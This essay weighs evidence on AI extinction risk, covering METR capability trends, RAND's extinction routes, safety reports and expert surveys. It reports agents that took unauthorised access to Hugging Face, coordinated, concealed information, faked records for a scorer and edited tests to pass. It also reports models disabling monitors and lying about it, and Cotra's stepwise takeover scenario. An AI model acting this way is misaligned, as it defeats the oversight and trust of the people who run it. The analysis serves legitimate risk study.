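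In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. If a researcher tries hundreds of scenarios and publishes the most sinister reply, that shows an AI system can produce such a reply, but not how often it does.

This criticism applies only partly to the incidents of 2026. Nobody designed ExploitGym to see whether agents would attack another company, and the systems the agents entered were real. But the agents were in an unusual situation, with instructions to hack something, reduced safeguards and sometimes an impossible task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

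Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would have taken them in a real one.

### How fast abilities are growing

A system that can work for only a few minutes cannot carry out a plan to take power. METR measures how long a task a model can handle by its "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR says time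 horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

If that pace continued to the end of 2030, the time horizon would pass 300,000 hours, or roughly 170 years of full-time work. If each doubling took twice as long, it would be about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half. Nobody knows which is closer, and the trend could also speed up or stop. But anyone who bases a forecast for 2030 only on today's systems is assuming that a very rapid trend is about to end.

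Time horizons do not measure how dangerous a model is. The tasks mostly involve software, and METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check. A 50% success rate would also be poor for an agent that had to avoid getting caught. If a plan had ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success, it would work about once in 1,000 attempts. The odds improve if agents can retry the stages that fail or share what they learn, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

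AI is also doing more of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), but the amount of code is weak evidence of who had the ideas.

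METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. Readers cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR is right, developers have less time to learn from one generation of models before they build the next.

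### From these findings to extinction

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, describes how something like it could lead to a takeover. She imagines agents that secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, weaken its security, and recruit newer and more capable models. They gradually gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems, which could let the agents seize power by force.

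The table compares each step of this argument with the evidence so far. It adds the last step, because Cotra's argument ends with a takeover.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces behaviour that developers did not intend | Strong: many incidents and experiments | How well better training will prevent it |
| Agents take access that nobody gave them | Strong, in tests with weak safeguards | How often it happens in ordinary use |
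| Agents pursue a shared aim beyond their own tasks | One clear case, lasting several days | Any case in which the aim outlasted the test |
| Agents hide from people and keep themselves running | Weak: a few notes about concealment, and faked records meant for a scorer | Any case of agents doing so for long |
| Newer models join them, and people cannot remove them | None | The whole step |
| They gain control of a company, then of governments | None | The whole step |
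| Everyone dies | None | A reason and a means to kill everyone |

Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which does not mean that the probability of a takeover is above 50%. She is comparing the incident with the cheating that was typical six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its own work would pass. Scale and cooperation have increased since then, but there is no way to measure the distance to a takeover, and the steps that agents have not been seen to take may be much harder than the ones they have already taken.

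The largest gap is between cheating on a test and pursuing a lasting aim. Most of the agents on the message board stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack quickly lost momentum. Nothing suggests they had prepared to survive this. One reader replied to Cotra that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. That explanation fits the evidence at least as well as "rogue" intentions. It is only partly comforting, because the argument that AI could end humanity does not depend on rogue intentions.

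Cotra's best reply is that the agents could easily have concealed more if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. She expects leading agents to be able to keep themselves running secretly inside a company by about the end of February 2027. She also fears that future agents will hide their tracks so well that there is no clear warning before it is too late. That may be true, but it makes her view harder to test, because a year with no detected misbehaviour could mean either that agents behaved well or that nobody caught them. Independent investigators would need to plant known examples of misbehaviour and measure how many the company's monitors detect.

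Counting incidents can also mislead. Suppose someone starts with a 1% estimate of catastrophe and thinks the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises the estimate to about 2%. If the same person treated OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four as 23 independent pieces of evidence, each that strong, the estimate would rise above 99.99%. That would be absurd, because the cases come from only two companies with similar training methods, and all four of Anthropic's involved the same testing partner.

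Huang's claim that the warnings are not grounded in science is therefore wrong about the early steps of the argument, which researchers have tested and in some cases observed outside the laboratory. But no experiment or incident establishes either Hinton's estimate of 10% or Huang's of 0%. The evidence would become much more worrying if agents kept pursuing an aim after their task had ended, hid that aim from investigators, and passed it on to a newer model.

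## Reading the formal risk assessments

Huang and Hinton have each given a number with very little supporting reasoning. A formal risk assessment names a hazard, describes how it could lead to harm, lists the conditions required for that to happen, and gives the evidence for each. Readers who disagree can then point to the step they think is wrong.

Aircraft makers take this furthest. To certify an airliner, they must show that any failure that would destroy it is "extremely improbable", which in practice means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, so they measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. People who assess AI have no such failure rates, so they can describe how it could cause extinction and under what conditions, but they struggle to estimate how likely that is.

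### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they excluded any disaster that left survivors, such as the collapse of society.

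They looked at three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route.
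- **Engineered disease.** The team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an attacker would have to reach them too.
- **Altering the climate.** Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, even if only near the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Someone would have to make them in enormous quantities without international monitors noticing.

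The third route was the hardest to reconcile with the team's hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study as calling this route "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, but also as saying that AI's contribution is unclear. A government or company could in principle do the same thing without AI.

Killing everyone is far harder than killing very many people. A disease that killed 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million alive, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an attacker would have to kill more than 99.9999%. The last survivors would also be the hardest to find, because they would be on remote islands or would have cut themselves off early. The collapse of society would shut down the power stations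 and factories that the attacker needed to kill them.

Forecasters seem to agree. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses predictions from a forecasting tournament held in late 2022 to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic, if one happened, would end in extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The implied chance is 0.2% for the superforecasters and 3.9% for the experts. If AI created a 5% chance of such a pandemic by the end of 2030, the resulting risk of extinction would be 0.01% on the superforecasters' figure and about 0.2% on the experts'. The first is the level suggested earlier as "too small to matter", and the second is about 20 times higher.

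RAND's team also listed four things an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI system would need all four to cause extinction. The fourth supports the sceptics' argument that AI physically depends on people. It also limits what deliberate misuse could do. A terrorist could supply the objective, but would still need machines that kept hunting for survivors after the electricity failed. Misuse is therefore much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction.

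The first requirement is more doubtful. According to the study, extinction by these three routes is plausible only if somebody intends it, and even then anyone trying to cause it would face "significant constraints". But Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of what a superintelligent system does with the world's resources. People have wiped out many species without intending to, by clearing forests for farmland.

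RAND's three routes also begin with humanity in charge and able to respond. An AI system that had already taken control would not need to kill billions of people quickly or in secret. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the countries they conquer, because they only have to make resistance hopeless. The team left out this kind of takeover because it studied only direct ways to kill everyone, so we can learn little from its findings about disempowerment or about an extinction that came long afterwards. But anyone who argues that extinction could follow a takeover has to explain how the takeover would happen, and the evidence so far covers only its early steps.

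Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to cause extinction but "not absurd" to say it could. He thinks developers might create a system with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. Somani, Friedman and other RAND researchers were concerned about lesser failures. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), they advised governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures.

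### What AI adds in biology

Engineered disease is the one route to extinction for which researchers have measured how much AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

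This is better evidence than a written test of what a model knows, because laboratory work depends on practical skill. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit to novices from those models, but not a moderate one.

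The models are also more than a year old, and the trial did not measure how much AI might help trained biologists. Developers have had to judge newer models in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

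Anthropic uses two thresholds for help with chemical or biological weapons. The lower one covers existing types of weapons, and the higher one covers novel ones. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

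The higher threshold is more relevant to extinction. Humanity has survived every disease so far, so a weapon that killed everyone would almost certainly have to be new. Reaching the lower threshold is still serious, since a known disease could kill millions. Reaching it means that Anthropic thinks Claude needs safeguards against being used to make a weapon, not that anyone has used it to make one.

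Those safeguards can fail too. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about existing kinds of weapons, and had to revise its assessment of that risk for the worse. An assessment therefore needs separate evidence about the model's abilities and the reliability of its filters.

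### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began after a 2023 summit at which governments asked for a shared account of the evidence. It does not recommend policies. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers and Kapoor was a writer, so people on opposite sides of the argument about extinction worked on it.

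Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control:

- **Capability.** The systems must be able to undermine human control, for example by deceiving people, evading monitors, or copying themselves to other computers.
- **Propensity.** They must tend to use those abilities harmfully, because somebody told them to or because training left them misaligned.
- **Opportunity.** People must use them somewhere they can do damage. This depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.

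Unlike RAND's list, this one does not require an intention to kill anyone. It covers a much wider range of outcomes, including some that people would survive. Bengio and colleagues discuss the gradual handover of decisions to AI in another chapter.

In February they found that AI systems did not meet the first condition. Models had disabled simulated monitors and made false statements about doing so, but only in laboratories, and they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Models could not reliably carry out key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Agents also lost track of long tasks, and a real loss of control would require them to combine several abilities over a long period.

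Part of this is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues described time horizons as doubling every seven months since 2019, about half the speed that METR reported in November. They also wrote before OpenAI's agents spent days attacking a real company. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still cited their finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but added that some agents had begun to act like the systems people fear. The finding probably still holds, because nobody has caught agents keeping themselves running for long despite people's efforts to stop them, but the margin is smaller than it was in February.

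The third condition, opportunity, matters most for Huang's argument because containment removes it even if the system is capable and misaligned. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may face pressure to spend less on containment when it is expensive or slow to develop. They also note that companies may want to use AI where failure would do the most harm, including in AI research.

The formal risk assessments record a disagreement about severity without settling it. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others find them implausible because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and say there is not enough evidence to tell how the behaviour of today's systems would carry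 over to more capable ones.

That conclusion conflicts with a confident estimate of 0% as much as with one of 90%. It also arose partly because a committee had to satisfy people who disagree, so "uncertain" does not show that the true probability lies somewhere in the middle.

### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report revealed that the company had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest known model until then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

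Companies have a reason to rate their own products as safe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz nevertheless took Anthropic's report as mildly good news, because the company had disclosed alarming things it did not have to disclose. His view depended on the company not having left out the worst. An outside index from summer 2025, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, was harsher about companies' planning against existential risks, giving no developer more than a D.

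On automated research, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it was "plausible" that the company had passed two overall. Using figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

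METR criticised the public wording for understating the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous. METR had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, and expected the company to revise the public version.

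METR published its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up on 5 November, after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data. Their main measure combines results from many benchmarks into one index of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

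The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. With the 1.9 result, this implies that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" may therefore have been literally true of AI's own contribution, but it was poor communication because readers could not tell whether the company was at 1.2 or 1.97.

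Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss, and says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

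Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold applies if a speedup is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It had moved from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months, partly because of expectations about the future, which any forecast for 2030 must also rely on.

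### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI adopted a different kind of assessment in November 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said it would write safety cases and review each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. A safety case is an argument for a claim such as "this model will not cause serious harm while our staff use it", whereas a rating gives only a verdict on a risk.

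The company can support such a claim with broadly three arguments: the model cannot do serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or the model would not try. The first is the easiest to test, but it stops being available as models improve, and the company then has to rely on the other two. Both have known weaknesses. Safeguards failed at Hugging Face, and models that recognise a test may behave better in it than they would elsewhere.

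Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

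A safety case is therefore useful only if its reviewers are willing to reject it. An AI company that starts from Huang's figure of 0% risk would, like the Nimrod's assessors, be writing a document to support a conclusion it had already reached.

### Words where a probability might be

None of these assessments gives a probability of human extinction, so nobody can cite them as the source of Hinton's 10% or Huang's 0%. RAND's team doubted that such estimates were useful for making policy and instead examined which routes to extinction were possible. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood uncertain. Anthropic and METR rate catastrophic risk in words, and a safety case covers one model in one use.

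Words also hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's ratings have the same problem. In 2025 it called the risk of sabotage by two of its models "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. The reader has to guess what "significant" means.

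The difference matters because small risks add up. Suppose leading companies together release 15 models a year, or 60 by the end of 2030, and each model has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. "Low" could mean a 0.1% risk per model, which gives a total risk of 5.8%. It could also mean 0.001%, which gives a total of 0.06%, almost a hundred times lower.

Assessors can reasonably decline to give a number when they have no failure rates to base it on. But they could at least say what range of probabilities they mean by "low", even if it is very wide. METR gives a confidence interval for how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but uses only a word to describe how dangerous they are.

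| Assessment | What it covers | Finding | Bearing on "0% by 2030" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | The death of every human being | Very hard, but two of three routes remain open in principle | Supports a very low figure, but not zero |
| Biology trial | Novices using AI from mid-2025 | No significant difference | Slight, since the models are old |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Loss of control | Beyond the systems of February 2026; experts disagree about later ones | Leaves the question open |
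| Anthropic, August | Its own models up to July | "Low" for misalignment and for automated research | Does not cover the models of 2030 |
| METR, November | Automated research at Anthropic | "Low" in July, with progress about twice as fast | The same, and suggests the rating could soon be out of date |
| OpenAI's safety cases | One model in one use | Depends on the case | None |

RAND's findings will last longer than Anthropic's because they rest mainly on physical facts that will change slowly before 2030, such as how widely people are scattered and how many it takes to run a power station. Anthropic's findings depend on what its models can do, which changes every few months. Someone who wants to argue that extinction by 2030 is very unlikely should therefore rely on the obstacles RAND identified, not on a developer's rating of "low". Those obstacles protect people much less against losing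 control of AI, which can happen without anyone reaching the last few thousand survivors.

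## Reading the surveys of experts

None of the formal assessments gives a probability of extinction, so people who want a number usually turn to surveys. Huang told Klein that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist gave it. The same is true of an average of 2,000 scientists' numbers, unless their individual errors cancel out.

### The AI Impacts survey

The figure that people quote most often, a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, comes from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, and offered them $50 each to take part. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, or 15%. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, each person received one of three questions about extinction, at random:

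| Outcome to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI causes human extinction, or disempowerment that is as severe and permanent | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the 5% is for something close to an existential catastrophe, and the figure for extinction alone could be much lower. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts this in a reply to critics (Grace, in *FAQ*) because some respondents commented on other outcomes.

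Most of these researchers were optimists. When asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% thought good results were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" results such as extinction. The researchers also disagreed about which speed of AI progress would be best for humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster, and the rest chose the current speed. Huang could also fairly point out that 55% thought people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

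The answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced faster than the respondents expected. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

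AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. When a forum user asked for newer results, Grace replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). AI Impacts has apparently not published them yet, so we don't know whether the events of the past three years have changed researchers' minds.

### Mean and median

IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) calls the 5% an "average estimate". It is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean was more than three times as high. Suppose ten people give these probabilities, in per cent:

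0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

Both middle answers are 5, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. These ten made-up answers have almost exactly the same median and mean as the 1,321 real ones, and show how both figures can be correct. The person who said 80% accounts for almost half of the mean. If that person had said 99%, the mean would have risen to 18.2% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

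The median can also mislead, because it hides how much the answers differ. If the four most worried people had all said 6%, the median would still be 5%, even though nobody in the group would then think a catastrophe at all likely. In the real survey, the middle half of the answers to the first question covered a range of 19 percentage points, so the researchers were nowhere near agreeing on 5%.

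The median better describes a typical researcher. Someone who thinks each of the ten answers is equally likely to be the true probability should use the mean, just as someone torn between 0.1% and 10% should report about 5%. But that means giving the answer of 80% as much weight as each of the two answers of zero, and a survey gives no reason for or against doing that.

### How the wording changes the answer

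The second question in the table is narrower than the first. If people's failure to control AI causes their extinction, then AI has caused it, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the mean answer to the second question was 3.2 percentage points higher, and the median was twice as high. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

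Grace and colleagues found larger effects in questions about timing. The researchers they surveyed gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Answers also depended on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. Those asked for the year when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away on average, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years.

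The most extreme case comes from a different study, by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2023. They showed some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. If AI researchers reacted similarly, a 5% median could become a tiny fraction of 1%.

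Grace doubts that they would. Someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small risks, gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest. These are good reasons to think most respondents meant roughly what they typed. But they don't show that the usual format produces better estimates than the one with the lightning, which nobody has tried on a large group of AI researchers.

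Some researchers AI Impacts contacted objected to its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to answer the questions after reading them. He thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything. The second objection is a fair criticism of the question about good and bad results, but the three questions about extinction made no such assumption.

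Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do, or when, and he is right that this makes the answers hard to interpret. But describing a mechanism would also have influenced the answers, since the one version that mentioned a cause produced the highest estimates. Carlsmith's method of estimating each step separately shows the reasoning, though it has its own biases.

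Grace replies to the critics that it is worth finding out whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She also points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before AI Impacts mentioned extinction.

### Asking what worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked a more open question. In the summer of 2024 it invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, 4.3% of the number invited. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey.

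O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. They sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, and only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. They conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

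The 3.4% is partly a result of how the team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the disempowerment category was about humanity eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable, which is an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That is an upper limit, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories and some of these worries were milder.

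A person's greatest worry may also not be their only one. Asked what worried them most about their house, perhaps 3% of homeowners would say fire and many more would say the mortgage. The rest could still believe their houses might burn down, and most of them would have fire insurance. The survey suggests only that few researchers put the existential threat first, but a member of the London team gave an article about it the headline "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not" (Karanam).

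The two surveys' findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of those asked thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger on the list. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. The London team also found that 5% of researchers who consider human-level AI inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't consider it inevitable.

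### Estimates for 2030

Neither of those surveys can test Huang's 0%, because neither asked about 2030. The closest thing to a test comes from a panel of more than 300 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned regularly since June 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the institute asked them for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, with separate answers for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

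| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are upper limits on the chance of a quick extinction, not estimates of it. If progress is slow, the median expert's view is close to Huang's, because 0.08% rounds to zero. If progress is rapid, the figure for 2030 is about 12 times higher. Giving the two scenarios equal weight, and ignoring everything in between, yields roughly 0.5%. The question also left out disempowerment.

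*Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel, at first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance by 2030. But the question had actually asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. The answers don't show how likely the experts think rapid progress is. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the announcement after readers noticed the mistake.

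Another group of experts gave far higher figures for the same period. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants estimated the harm that 24 kinds of AI risk might do by 2030 if nobody made new efforts to reduce them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that their average estimate of the chance of a "catastrophic" result was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

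The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold, so a reader who remembers only the million deaths will overestimate how bad an outcome the participants had to predict. Even the million-death threshold is about 1/800 of the Forecasting Research Institute's. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very worried participants can raise, whereas the institute reports medians.

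The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be combined as if the risks were independent. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 always happened together, it would be only 10%. Several of the risks do overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against calculating it from the separate ones.

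The study is better evidence about what precautions might achieve. When participants assumed that companies and governments would make practical, affordable efforts, their estimates fell to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment. Participants had to imagine those efforts themselves, so they may have had very different policies in mind.

### Does building AI make someone an expert on its risks?

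AI researchers know more than most people about how training works and how it fails. Estimating the chance of extinction also requires knowing how governments respond to accidents, how diseases spread and how long power stations run without staff, which an AI researcher may never have studied. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their inconsistent answers about timing are a sign of this lack of forecasting expertise.

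One place to look for an advantage is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia. In the panel's first three rounds, the institute compared these groups' forecasts in 408 ways and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. People who build AI apparently expect a future broadly similar to the one expected by people who study labour markets, though the groups might still disagree about catastrophe, because the questions were about AI's progress and effects.

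Field surveyed AI experts to see how they differ, and found that they tended towards one of two outlooks. Experts with the first outlook see AI as a controllable tool, and are more likely to believe that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those with the second see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Huang's remarks about software without a will fit the first outlook.

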